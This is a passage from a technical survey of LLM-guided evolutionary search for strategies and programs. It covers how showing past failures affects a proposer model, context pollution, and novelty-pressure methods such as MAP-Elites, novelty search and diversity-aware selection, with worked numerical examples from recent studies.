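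Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the parent and the examples independently in one system. The parent could be the best strategy so far or a weighted draw from the whole archive. The prompt could contain the parent alone or the parent with the same top strategies every time. Cheong and colleagues' experiment would suit this test because their file already stored every template. Each of the five proposals in a round could start from a different past template, with a shorter prompt than the one that displayed four templates.

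## What do the worst strategies add?

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its weak agents so that it can return to them and build on them. The two worst templates in the Carnegie Mellon prompt had another purpose, which was to let the proposer learn from their failure. There are at least three ways to use a failure like this. In the delivery-route example from earlier:

- The prompt can show strategy E, which scored 20, as a warning.
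- It can show D, which goes to the nearest address next and scored 55, beside A, which also reorders the stops and scored 78. The reordering is the only difference, so the pair shows what it is worth.
- The system can keep the failures out of the prompt and count which features are common in bad strategies but rare in good ones. It then uses the counts to decide where to search next.

### Failures as warnings

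*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) tested successes and failures separately and together. An agent running on GPT-5.5 worked through four sequences of 200 tasks, and each task required it to find and use several software tools. After every 20 tasks, the model reviewed its work and wrote lessons from what had gone well and what had gone badly, keeping at most ten of each.

| Lessons in the prompt | Needed tools found (%) | Correct tool calls (%) | Turns per task | Correct final answers (%) |
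|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 50.5 | 6.1 | 68.1 |
| From failures | 81.0 | 49.0 | 6.3 | 71.0 |
| From successes | 78.7 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 72.2 |
| From both | 81.1 | 53.7 | 5.5 | 73.2 |

Lessons from failures helped the agent find more of the tools it needed, while lessons from successes made it more efficient. The agent did better with any lessons than with none, but the differences in final answers between the three kinds of memory could be due to chance.

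Two other experiments also got the best results from using successes and failures together. In *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026), an agent completed 61 per cent of simulated household tasks without memory, 84 per cent with corrections from failures, 87 per cent with memories of successes and 96 per cent with both. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) found that failed runs alone were more useful than successful runs alone on two benchmarks, and that both together were best. But one of the paper's two methods regressed most often with failed runs alone, at a rate of over 9 per cent on each benchmark.

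The memories in these experiments were mostly lessons for new tasks, but an archive search works on the same task every time and usually includes the failed attempts themselves in its prompt. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that including failed attempts can do serious harm. Eleven models were given reasoning problems either alone or with one or two wrong solutions and an instruction to check them before writing a new one. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of one of these models, Qwen3-8B, the Carnegie Mellon proposer.

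| Task | No attempts shown | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 (make 24 from four numbers) | 76.3 | 32.9 | 23.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 55.6 | 30.6 | 20.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.8 | 27.1 | 20.5 |
| HMMT 2024 (mathematics) | 21.9 | 22.3 | 27.0 |

HMMT 2024 was an exception. The strongest models lost much less, and sometimes nothing.

Accuracy still fell substantially on most tasks when the prompt labelled the solution as incorrect and warned against copying it. In Game of 24, the new solutions were also closer in structure to the wrong one than solutions written without it. However, the wrong solutions came from the best open models on each task, so they were plausible mistakes. A model is probably less likely to imitate a blank instruction labelled as the worst template.

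Warnings can also fail because the model is already likely to choose the bad option. *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026) tested language models that choose their next change from a fixed menu. They often proposed changes that the history in their prompt showed as rejected, and they tended to choose the same changes when the history was absent. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes a similar conflict for single words. A model told not to say "Paris" when asked about the capital of France often says it anyway, because the instruction doesn't overcome its strong tendency to give that answer.

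Whether past failures help seems to depend on how they are presented. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) compared condensed records of past attempts with abstract principles. With records, using only successes worked best on both models tested, but with principles, using only failures worked best on one of them.

In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026), a separate agent turns each failure into a short record of what went wrong, how widely the problem applies and what to do instead. The next agent must accept or reject each record and give a reason. On a set of scientific programming tasks, one record raised the pass rate from 31.6 to 36.8 per cent, while retrying without a record left it unchanged. These percentages fit a set of 38 tasks, which would mean that agents passed only two more tasks with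 the record. On three physics problems, agents solved none without records, one with records of successes, and all three with records of failures or with both. The collection held 43 records of failures and only 15 of successes, so the failures may have helped more because there were more of them.

Cheong and colleagues gave their proposer no such diagnosis, only the failed templates and their scores.

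### When failures crowd the prompt

Improvements are rare in a long search, so most of its history is attempts that did not help. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PACEvolve*, call this context pollution. They noticed that searches without a good solution early on rarely found one later. They hypothesize that the history in the prompt leads the model to propose similar attempts.

Their system, PACEvolve, manages the history in four ways:

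1. It separates ideas from experiments. Adding momentum to an optimizer is an idea, and trying a particular momentum value is an experiment under that idea. A model checks whether each new idea is really new or refines an old one.
2. It limits the number of experiments per idea and the number of ideas. When an idea reaches its limit, a model condenses the experiments into a few findings. When there are too many ideas, the model discards the least promising.
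3. It keeps a permanent record of what it discarded and compares new proposals with this record, so that the search doesn't rediscover old failures.
4. It backtracks when progress stalls. The system returns to an earlier state, usually one from near the start, and removes everything since then from the prompt.

To decide when to backtrack, the system measures how much of the remaining distance to the target each step covers. If *s* is the best error so far and *r* is the target,

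progress = (previous *s* − new *s*) / (previous *s* − *r*)

With a target of zero, reducing the error from 0.5 to 0.4 counts as progress of 0.2, and so does reducing it from 0.005 to 0.004. A step without improvement counts as zero. The system keeps a moving average of these values and backtracks when the average falls below a threshold.

Yan and colleagues tested the parts by adding them one at a time to a search that put a summary of every attempt in the prompt. They ran each version ten times, for 1,000 steps each, on the task of finding a formula for the motion of an oscillator. Organizing and pruning the history improved the average and best runs, but the worst runs still made little progress. Pruning removes only weak ideas, so if the best idea so far is a dead end, it stays in the prompt and keeps influencing the search. Backtracking eliminated the very poor runs, but it made the best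 runs slightly worse because it left fewer steps for refinement. Letting two parallel searches exchange solutions then improved the average again.

This is good evidence against an unmanaged history, but it doesn't show that failures in particular are harmful. The pruning step also introduced the idea pool, the summaries and the permanent record, and it shortened the prompt. And when a best idea persists despite being a dead end, the problem is with winners.

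Keeping only the best strategies may not work either. *LabBook* (2026) compared several ways of showing past experiments to a model over 30 rounds. In its full system, the model keeps compact notes and looks up old experiments as needed. The table gives scores on two of the paper's nine tasks, where higher is better.

| What the model could see | Heilbronn problem (spreading points in a convex region) | Pickup and delivery routes |
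|---|---|---|
| Notes, and any experiment it looked up | 0.945 | 0.994 |
| Notes, the latest experiment and the best one | 0.899 | 0.794 |
| Every experiment | 0.889 | 0.878 |

On the delivery task, the full history was more useful than the best experiment, even though it included all the failures. But it cost more than twice as much as the full system. In a search for machine-learning algorithms and their settings, however, *Tree-Structured Synergy of Large Language Models and Bayesian Optimization for Efficient CASH* (2026) found that the 20 best trials did better than the full history, with an average rank of 2.8 compared with 3.6 (lower is better).

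Context pollution is a weak objection to the Carnegie Mellon archive, because its prompt includes only two failures, which are too few to overfill it. Contextual drag is a stronger objection, because Cheng and colleagues found large effects from just one or two wrong solutions.

### A failure beside a success

*Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (Koh, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses failures to choose what to repair and successes to show what the repair must preserve. The system improves the prompt of a model that answers questions from retrieved text. A decision tree finds a group of similar questions that the model often gets wrong. A second model then receives some of these errors, along with correct answers from the same group, and proposes a change to the prompt. The system accepts the change only if accuracy improves on a separate set of 500 questions.

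In the experiment, many of the errors were answers in the wrong form, such as a whole sentence instead of a name or a year, while the correct answers nearby were short. The second model used this difference to add an instruction to give only the exact short answer.

The table shows how one such repair affected the model's accuracy on 500 held-out questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of evidence. Before the repair, the model answered 51.4 per cent correctly.

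| Examples shown | Accuracy after repair (%) | Errors fixed | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and nearby successes | 60.4 | 54 | 9 |
| Errors only | 54.6 | 35 | 19 |
| Random errors and successes | 59.0 | 52 | 14 |

Without successes to compare, the repair fixed fewer errors and broke twice as many correct answers. Most of the benefit came from including any successes, since random ones did almost as well as nearby ones. Koh and colleagues ran the experiment once, and the system accepted only one repair. It rejected the next proposal because it would have fixed 7 validation answers but broken 36.

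The failures here are wrong answers produced under one prompt, not failed prompts. Applying the method to an archive of strategies would mean pairing each failed strategy with a similar one that worked. Showing the two best and two worst strategies does not do this, because the best and worst may have very little in common.

### Counting what failures have in common

*Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues, 2026) uses failures without showing them to the proposer as warnings. A language model lists the concepts each new program uses and places them in a tree, from general to specific. In circle packing, for example, a general concept might be to start from a grid, and a more specific one to start from a hexagonal grid.

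The system then divides the archive into good and bad programs at a score threshold. It gives each program a weight for the draw of the next parent:

weight = p(concepts | good) / p(concepts | bad)

The numerator is the estimated probability that a good program has this set of concepts, and the denominator is the same probability for a bad program. The system estimates a probability for each concept from how often it occurs in each group, then multiplies these probabilities together.

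Suppose a general concept occurs in 1 of 10 good programs and 6 of 10 bad ones. A program with the concept gets a factor of 0.1 / 0.6 = 1/6, and one without it gets 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25. If two programs are otherwise alike, the one without the concept is therefore 13.5 times as likely to become the parent.

The bad programs provide a baseline here. If a concept occurs in 9 of 10 good programs and 9 of 10 bad ones, the ratio is 1, and the concept is probably just something the model usually writes. From the good programs alone, it would look essential.

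Leleu and colleagues compared the concept method with three other ways of choosing parents: always taking the best program, drawing from the top five, and drawing from the whole archive at random. All the methods except the last also drew 15 per cent of their parents at random. They ran each method 60 times on several problems in geometry and combinatorics, and each search had 25 rounds with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The concept method improved faster and had higher average scores. Its main advantage was fewer very poor runs.

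They then divided the runs into a better and a worse half by final score. Both halves identified the useful concepts about equally well, but the better half learned much more about which concepts to avoid. Leleu and colleagues conclude that the gains came mainly from avoiding bad concepts. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation. A run that finds much better programs also gets a sharper contrast between good and bad, so the stronger evidence against some concepts could be a result of success. Weighting parents by p(concepts | good) alone would test the conclusion more directly, but none of the three baselines does this.

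They also tested the method in a simulation where they knew the true value of every concept. It again beat the alternatives, and its estimates agreed well with the true values. But the simulation defined a program's quality as the sum of its concepts' values plus noise, which suits a method that scores concepts separately. In real programs, a concept may be harmful only in combination with another.

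### How little two failures can establish

Counts like these are informative only when the archive is reasonably large. The next table compares the earlier example with an archive of two good and two bad programs, in which only the two bad programs have the concept. The last column gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the concept has no effect and occurs at random.

| Archive | Good programs with the concept | Bad programs with the concept | Ratio | Smoothed ratio | Probability by chance (%) |
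|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 good, 10 bad | 1 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 3 |
| 2 good, 2 bad | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 17 |

The smaller archive gives a more extreme ratio from weaker evidence. A ratio of zero would rule out any program with the concept, apart from random draws. To prevent this, Leleu and colleagues add 0.1 to each count and 10.1 to each total, but the resulting ratio of 0.05 is still more extreme than the 0.18 from twenty programs. Adding 1 to each count and 2 to each total would be more cautious, giving (1/4) / (3/4), or about 0.33.

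Strategies also have many features, so when there are only two failures, they may share dozens that the winners lack. Each of those features would explain the failures equally well.

### What the Carnegie Mellon failures could teach

The first two failures in the Carnegie Mellon prompt, verbatim repetition and a blank instruction, added little because the proposer's task description already prohibited recreating the passage.

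The two templates that replaced them after round 0 differed from the winners in every setting.

| Setting | Two best | Two worst | All templates in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Epochs | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Pieces of text per training step | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| *r* | 32 | 64 | 64 |
| α | 64 | 128 | 128 |
| Dropout | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The four templates alone can't show which of these differences caused the failures. By round 4, the proposer had adopted the winners' learning rate, epochs and batch size but kept the losers' values for the other three settings. If it learned from the failures, it probably also used what it already knew about learning rates. Retraining on winners could also have produced the same change in settings.

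The failures were even less informative about strategy. By the last round, the linked analogies had disappeared and the paraphrases followed by implications had become dominant, although both had carried the same warning. The warning was wrong about the paraphrase strategy, since a nearly identical template had produced the round 2 peak.

That later template would have been the ideal comparison for the failed one, because together they would have shown that the instruction could work and that the settings were the problem. But the prompt left out templates with middling scores.

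To measure what the worst strategies contributed, Cheong and colleagues would need to run two more searches, one with only the best strategies in the prompt and one with only the worst, as in *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens*.

Researchers could first run a smaller test that needs no fine-tuning. They could take the prompt from round 1, make versions with the winners, the losers, both or neither, and sample a few hundred templates from the original Qwen3-8B with each. Counting the high learning rates and repeated strategies would show what the losers change. A fifth version could include the winners and replace the losers with one sentence saying that a learning rate of 0.005 ruined two earlier attempts. If that sentence worked as well as the two failed templates, the prompt would have room for two other strategies.

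## How can novelty pressure be added to an archive?

Replacing the two failed templates in the Carnegie Mellon prompt with templates that differ from the winners would add novelty pressure. A search can also favour difference outside the prompt, but most rules that favour difference need a way to measure it.

| Where the pressure acts | What the rule does | What it has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Keeps the best strategy of each kind, or removes near-duplicates | Which kind a strategy is, or how far apart two strategies are |
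| Scoring | Gives credit for being unlike past strategies | Distance to the nearest stored strategies |
| Survival | Weighs the variety of the whole population against its scores | Overlap among all the survivors |
| Start | Requests first strategies that differ from one another | Nothing |
| Proposers | Has several different models write the proposals | Nothing |
| Retained context | Shows good strategies that differ from one another | Distance to the strategies already chosen for the prompt |

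### Storage: one winner per cell

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe the best-known storage rule, MAP-Elites. The user picks a few features of interest and divides each into ranges, which gives a grid. In each round the system draws a random occupied cell, makes a changed copy of the strategy in it, and measures the copy's score and features. Then it applies this rule:

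```
cell ← features(new strategy)
if cell is empty or new score > occupant's score:
    put the new strategy in the cell
```

For the delivery-route strategies from earlier, the features could be the main approach and whether the strategy reorders stops afterwards.

| Main approach | No reordering | Reorders stops |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest address next | D (55) | A (78) |
| Separate districts | C (61) | empty |
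| Farthest address next | E (20) | empty |

The grid excludes strategy B, which scores 74, because A has a higher score in the same cell. The new strategy F, which scores 79, would replace A without affecting any other cell. A district plan that also reorders stops would enter the grid at any score, even 50, because its cell is empty.

C competes only with other district plans that don't reorder stops, so adding F can't displace it. If the four occupied cells stay the same, C has a one-in-four chance of becoming the parent in each round, and a 94 per cent chance of being chosen at least once in ten rounds. Under the top-two rule, C never reached the prompt. However, E has the same chance, so the search also spends about a quarter of its rounds on the farthest-address approach.

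Mouret and Clune expect progress in one cell to lead to progress in others, since a changed copy of one cell's strategy may be the best in another. They also warn that some cells may stay empty, either because the combination of features is impossible or because the search never finds an example. Six features with ten ranges each give a million cells, far more than a search with a few hundred evaluations can fill.

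### Storage: removing near-duplicates

Yazdani, Omidvar and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, do without a grid. Their proposer writes complete algorithms for problems such as vehicle routing. The system embeds each algorithm's name, description and code, and the distance between two algorithms is 1 minus the cosine. The archive holds at most 100 algorithms, and the system prunes it in three steps:

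1. If two algorithms are almost identical, it removes one of them.
2. If two are fairly close and their scores are nearly equal, it removes one of them.
3. If more than 100 remain, it repeatedly finds the closest pair and removes the lower scorer.

The third step exempts the best algorithm and its four nearest neighbours. The best algorithm would survive without the exemption because it can never be the lower scorer of a pair, so the exemption only makes a difference for the neighbours, which the search uses as material for refinement.

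ATLAS also groups its archive into clusters and spreads its proposals across them. It refines the best algorithm and its neighbours, refines the leading algorithm of every other cluster, and combines algorithms from different clusters.

For comparison, the researchers adapted Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), an established search method that keeps the highest scorers. Both systems used the same model (GPT-5 mini), prompts for changing algorithms, repair procedure and token budget, and each had five runs. The table gives the percentage by which each system's average result fell short of the best human-designed method.

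| Problem | Adapted EoH | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-shop scheduling | 0.782 | 0.347 |
| Vehicle routing | 3.815 | 0.094 |
| Vehicle routing with time windows | 4.520 | 0.000 |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 1.324 | 0.460 |

ATLAS won on all four, but it differed from EoH both in what it stored and in where it made its proposals. A second experiment, which kept the same archive rules but made proposals only around the best algorithm, helps to separate the two. ATLAS then had a gap of 3.620 per cent on vehicle routing and 0.814 per cent on flow-shop scheduling, about the same as EoH. Storing varied algorithms apparently did little unless the search also made proposals around them. The Carnegie Mellon archive had the same problem, because it kept every template but the search never returned to most of them.

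Refining the best algorithm still mattered. Without this refinement, the gap on vehicle routing was 0.668 per cent, compared with 0.094 per cent for the full system.

### Scoring: distance to the nearest neighbours

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search, which ignores the score and selects only for difference. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) gives the example of a robot in a maze. The usual score would be how close the robot gets to the exit, whereas novelty search rewards it for ending up somewhere new. This can help in a maze with dead ends near the exit, where a robot rewarded for getting closer can get stuck.

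*Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) defines the novelty of a strategy as its average distance to its *k* nearest neighbours in behaviour:

novelty = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *dₖ*) / *k*

The neighbours can come from the archive or the current population. If *k* is 2 and a new strategy's distances to the stored ones are 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, its novelty is the mean of the two smallest distances, (0.1 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.2. A strategy whose two nearest neighbours are at distances of 0.5 and 0.6 has a novelty of 0.55.

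Averaging distance over the whole archive would be misleading, because a copy of a stored strategy can score as very novel. Suppose nine stored strategies are nearly identical and a tenth is at distance 1 from all of them. An exact copy of the tenth is at an average distance of 0.9 from the archive, but its novelty is zero if only the nearest stored strategy is counted (*k* = 1).

The archive stops the search from going in circles. If the system compared new strategies only with the current population, it could abandon a region and later reward a return to it as novel. *BR-NS* (Salehi and Coninx, 2021) explains that a badly chosen limit on the archive's size can cause the same cycling, while a large archive slows the neighbour search. Speed hardly matters for a language-model search with a few hundred strategies, because evaluating one strategy takes far longer than comparing it with the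 rest. The paper also warns that distances become less meaningful when behaviours consist of many numbers, which is more relevant here because text embeddings often have more than a thousand.

*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones* reports that novelty search, which rewards only novelty, gets lost in domains without restrictions. In the Carnegie Mellon experiment, it would have favoured the two templates that ruined the copies with a learning rate of 0.005, because they behaved unlike anything else in the batch. Most later methods therefore combine novelty with the ordinary score.

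Novelty pressure can work well with a good measure of behaviour. Zhang and Lu used their comparison of intermediate solutions to promote variety in two program-search systems, EoH and FunSearch, and performance improved on three algorithm-design tasks.

### Survival: a price for overlap

Ogawa and Mori (2026), in *T-GADE*, apply the pressure when the system decides which strategies to keep. They borrow a formula from thermodynamics and choose the survivors that minimize

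*F* = average error − *T* × *H*

where *H* measures the variety of the group and *T*, the "temperature", sets how much variety counts. At *T* = 0, only the errors matter.

The programs pack items into bins as the items arrive. Each program's result is its excess, the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum. The error in the formula is proportional to this excess. To compare behaviour, the system runs each program on the same 5,000 items and records, for every placement, how full the chosen bin became and how tight the fit was compared with the other options. Two programs with different code but identical placements therefore count as copies.

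*H* is the logarithm of a determinant, which shrinks as the programs' records overlap. When the group already has one program, adding a second with cosine similarity *c* costs about −*T* log(1 − *c*²), with a small constant to keep the cost of an exact copy finite. With the paper's settings and *T* = 0.001, the costs in percentage points of excess are:

| Similarity to the program already kept | Cost |
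|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 1 (a copy) | 1.24 |

At this temperature, a copy beats a completely different program only if its excess is at least 1.24 points lower. The eight programs in a typical final population differed in excess by only about 0.15 points, so copies had almost no chance of winning.

Ogawa and Mori tested seven temperatures, with ten runs each, in two versions of the system. In the version that allowed copies, every run at *T* = 0 ended with eight copies of a single program. At *T* = 0.001, training results were better than at *T* = 0 in all ten paired runs, and the median excess fell from 0.614 to 0.548 per cent. Results on unseen items were better in nine of the ten pairs, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

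The other version kept only one program for each score. Its best median, 0.508 per cent, came with no diversity term, and at the highest temperature it did worse in all ten pairs. Banning equal scores had apparently already prevented the collapse. The two versions replaced their populations in different ways and used different random seeds, so comparisons between them are less reliable than comparisons within each.

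With the extra variety, more new records came from parents other than the current best. In the family trees for the version with copies, these parents produced only 3 per cent of new records at *T* = 0, but 52 per cent at *T* = 0.001 and 60 per cent at *T* = 0.01. However, the median excess at *T* = 0.01 was 0.604, almost as bad as with no diversity term.

T-GADE's main result is that it beat EoH in nine of ten runs. That comparison used *T* = 0 and tested an extra step in which the same language model tries to repair each program after its evaluation, so the result is not evidence for novelty pressure.

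### Start: requesting different seeds

Most program searches start from a single program and have to move away from its approach to find others. *LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) uses a small part of its budget to create varied starting programs. A large model writes four seed programs one after another. Each prompt contains the earlier seeds, with any error messages, and an instruction to use a fundamentally different algorithm. A smaller model then writes 20 variants of each seed.

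Tanveer keeps weak seeds because small edits to a good program might never reach the part of the search space those seeds occupy. The archive is a variant of MAP-Elites with about 50 cells, and the seeds also calibrate it by showing what range of features to expect.

The table gives the average of three runs for the full system and two reduced versions. Transaction scheduling means ordering database operations to avoid conflicts. Spot scheduling means deciding when to run a job on cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time.

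| Version | Transaction scheduling | Spot scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 68.3 | 50.2 |
| No diverse seeds | 62.8 | 42.3 |
| Weaker features for the cells | 68.0 | 45.2 |

Removing the seeds hurt performance most. On spot scheduling, the search barely improved on its starting point. But this version also omitted the calibration and spaced its cells evenly, so the missing seeds may not explain the whole drop.

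Yazdani and colleagues start in a similar way. When they asked for algorithms without showing any earlier ones, the answers often clustered around textbook methods, so they followed up with prompts that showed earlier algorithms and asked for something different.

The same request can be repeated throughout a search. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (Colas, Perez et al., 2026) shows the proposer a parent and two programs from outside the parent's lineage, and asks it either to improve the parent or to propose a fundamentally different strategy. LEVI regularly shows a model the best programs from three clusters and asks for a program that belongs to none of them.

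Such a request works only if the model can produce something different. On a problem about spreading work evenly across processors, LEVI averaged 63.9 when a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, answered the request. With the small model, all three runs stopped at about 57.2, and their best programs had the same structure. On transaction scheduling, though, the small model did slightly better, with 67.4 against 64.7.

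### Proposers: mixing model families

Models that tend to repeat themselves may each repeat different things, so combining their searches may add novelty. *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) tested this in Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer memory. Each model ran its own MAP-Elites search on a grid whose two axes were the amount of memory a program touches and the program's length multiplied by its average survival time. At the end of each round, the searches exchanged their best programs. Each program received was added to the receiving search's opponents, and also to its archive if the program's cell there was empty.

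The researchers compared three arrangements with nearly equal numbers of model calls per round: one search with 250 calls, four searches by the same model with 62 calls each, and four searches by different models with 62 calls each. The four models in the last arrangement were GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table describes the final archives after merging the four searches. The last column is the sum of the scores of all occupied cells.

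| Arrangement | Cells filled (%) | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 63.0 | 20.46 |
| Four searches, same model | 59.0 | 29.85 |
| Four searches, different models | 80.6 | 45.90 |

Running four searches with the same model did not fill more cells, but running them with different models did. The share of received programs that landed in an empty cell also rose, from 9–35 per cent with one model to 42–48 per cent with four. The total scores are less certain, because a figure caption in the paper contradicts this table and reports higher totals for the same-model searches.

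A mixed group is also more likely to include a model that is good at the game, which could help even if variety did not. Against programs written by people, each model's search did better in the mixed group than alongside copies of itself. But the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gained the least (from 82.5 to 85.0 per cent wins or ties), and the weakest, Claude Haiku 4.5, gained the most (from 53.8 to 70.0 per cent). The weaker models may have benefited from the stronger ones' programs rather than from variety.

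In the Carnegie Mellon experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote the templates, applied them and learned from the results. Other models could have written some of the templates while Qwen3-8B did everything else, although the system would then have been less self-improving.

### Retained context: choosing a varied set of examples

*LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (Michailidis, Tsouros and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest test of what to show the proposer. It covers scheduling, packing and similar problems that people write as a list of variables and rules and then give to a general-purpose solver. The same problem can be written in many ways, some much faster to solve than others. The proposer, a frozen DeepSeek V4 Flash, received a correct but slow version and had to rewrite it so that it could be solved faster.

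Every run stored all its attempts, but the main versions differed in which ones the prompt displayed. Each displayed attempt came with its explanation and measured solving time. Each version had three runs of 100 proposals on each of eight problems. The system chose its final answer using separate validation examples, and the researchers measured the speedup on 16 further examples.

The new rule, Profile-Diverse Retention, selects up to five attempts that are fast but behave differently. Each valid attempt has a profile made from its solving times on the eight training examples. The rule takes the logarithms of these times and scales them for each example from 0 (fastest attempt) to 1 (slowest). The distance between two attempts is the root-mean-square difference between their profiles. An attempt that is quick on small examples can therefore be far from one that is quick on large examples,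 even if their total times are equal.

The rule picks the fastest attempt first. It then repeatedly adds the attempt with the highest value of

λ × quality + (1 − λ) × distance

where quality runs from 0 for the slowest attempt to 1 for the fastest, and distance is measured to the nearest attempt already chosen. Michailidis and colleagues set λ to 0.5. Here is an invented example with two candidates for the second place:

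| Candidate | Quality | Distance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of the fastest attempt | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.475 + 0.025 = 0.50 |
| Different attempt | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65 |

The different attempt wins, and the near-copy would win only if λ were above 0.65. The choice for third place also considers distance from the attempt just added. Another attempt almost identical to that one, with quality 0.60 and distance 0.05, would have a value of 0.325, so the near-copy would now beat it.

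The table compares the rule with three alternatives. The averages are geometric means over 24 runs. The last column leaves out covering arrays, one of the eight problems. Excluding this problem makes a large difference to the comparison.

| What the prompt shows | Average speedup | 95% interval | Median speedup | Average without covering arrays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five fast and different attempts | 2.26× | 1.44–3.65 | 1.48× | 1.93× |
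| No attempts (independent sampling) | 1.99× | 1.27–3.18 | 1.75× | 2.20× |
| Five fastest attempts | 1.74× | 1.18–2.55 | 1.44× | 1.82× |
| All attempts | 1.55× | 1.12–2.28 | 1.04× | 1.65× |

The diverse prompt had the highest average and the full history had the lowest. But all four intervals overlap, and independent sampling had the highest median.

The fairest comparison for the diverse prompt is with the version that used the five fastest attempts, because the two differed only in the selection rule. When their runs were paired by problem, the diverse prompt did better in 10 pairs, worse in 11 and equally well in 3. Its average advantage was a factor of 1.30, with an interval from 0.95 to 2.05, so the data are compatible with no advantage.

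Much of the diverse prompt's lead comes from one run on covering arrays, which are compact sets of tests in which every combination of a few settings appears at least once. The 23rd proposal in that run made the solver 250.7 times faster by fixing the order of the first columns, which leaves far fewer possibilities to search. In a geometric mean over 24 runs, this result multiplies the average by 250.7^(1/24), or about 1.26. If the run had only matched the original version, the average would have been about 1.8, below independent sampling and barely above the five fastest.

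One very large gain in 24 runs isn't enough evidence that the diverse prompt makes such gains more likely, and the other two runs on the same problem gained little. Producing rare, very large gains may still be the purpose of novelty pressure.

Michailidis and colleagues conclude that strategies which keep the context diverse do better than those which show only recent or fast attempts. Their diverse strategies include independent sampling and a version of EoH that shows measured results and sometimes includes instructions to try a fundamentally different approach, which reached 2.04×. Without measured results, the same version reached only 1.80×. Diverse retention that began with ten independent proposals reached 1.65×, less than showing the five fastest attempts, so the evidence that diversity is the common cause is weak.

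Independent sampling was also the most expensive option, at $0.17 per run compared with $0.12 for the diverse prompt, because the model reasoned from scratch each time and wrote about 50% more text. It stopped improving earlier too, typically finding its best attempt at the 26th proposal, while the other versions typically kept improving until somewhere between the 48th and the 78th. Showing past attempts might therefore help more with a larger budget.

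Cheong and colleagues could have used this selection rule without further evaluating their own templates. They had already measured each template's accuracy on 50 training passages, and those results could serve as its profile. They would have had to test the four human templates first, because the scores for those came from another experiment.

### How novelty pressure fails

How well a novelty rule works depends on how it measures difference. In the Carnegie Mellon search without an archive, a rule based on text embeddings would have given some credit for each new ordering of the same metaphors and paradoxes. ATLAS has the same weakness in principle, and Yazdani and colleagues point out that its regions are not verified families of algorithms. But they inspected the code of the leading algorithms from several regions and found that those algorithms used different main methods.

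Measuring novelty by behaviour avoids rewarding templates that differ only in wording, but noise can then be mistaken for novelty. Cheong and colleagues tested each template with three generated texts per passage. Even two identical templates would produce different texts and accuracies, so their profiles would differ. Testing the same template twice would show how much distance arises by chance, and the novelty rule could ignore any smaller distance.

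A badly chosen grid can eliminate the strategies it should protect. Suppose the delivery-route grid sorted programs by length, and B and C were both medium. B, with a score of 74, would replace C, with 61, and the archive would lose its only district plan while keeping two versions of nearest-address-next. Very narrow ranges cause the opposite problem, since every small variant gets its own cell and no longer has to compete.

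Tanveer tested a version that sorted programs by weaker features, their length and a standard diversity measure, instead of by structural features such as loops and comparisons. On spot scheduling, this version scored five points lower on average, and 77 per cent of the programs in its archives belonged to only two families. Its three runs scored 49.3, 44.1 and 42.3, so a poor grid did not always ruin the search. On transaction scheduling, where nearly all the good programs belonged to one family anyway, the change made almost no difference.

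Even real differences between archive entries can be useless. LEVI's archives were most spread out without diverse seeds, but low-scoring programs filled the extra space. In the version of T-GADE with copies, raising the temperature from 0.001 to 0.1 widened the gap between the best and worst survivors from 0.15 to 3.89 percentage points and eliminated nearly all of the improvement. The selection rule of Michailidis and colleagues could also overvalue a poor attempt because it is different. With λ = 0.5, the slowest valid attempt has a value of 0.50 if its distance is 1, the same as the near-copy in the example. Requiring a minimum quality before distance counts would prevent this.

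Novel but useless strategies waste the most time when evaluation is slow. Rejecting a duplicate before testing it saves an evaluation, but a novel strategy needs a full test to determine whether it is any good.

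## When is novelty pressure needed, and when does narrowing help?

Novelty pressure takes up evaluations that may be more useful elsewhere if the search is still improving. The oldest argument for novelty pressure comes from deceptive problems, where the route to the best solution passes through low-scoring ones and a search that follows the score gets stuck.

### Low scores on the way to high ones

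In an invented example, a strategy has one setting with nine possible values, and the search can move only one value at a time.

| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 40 | 50 | 60 | 45 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 100 |

A search that starts at 0 and accepts only improvements climbs to 2 and stops, because both neighbours score lower. It would have to jump five values at once to find a better score. A search that moves to any value it has not yet tried continues through scores of 45, 30 and 20 and reaches the best value after eight steps.

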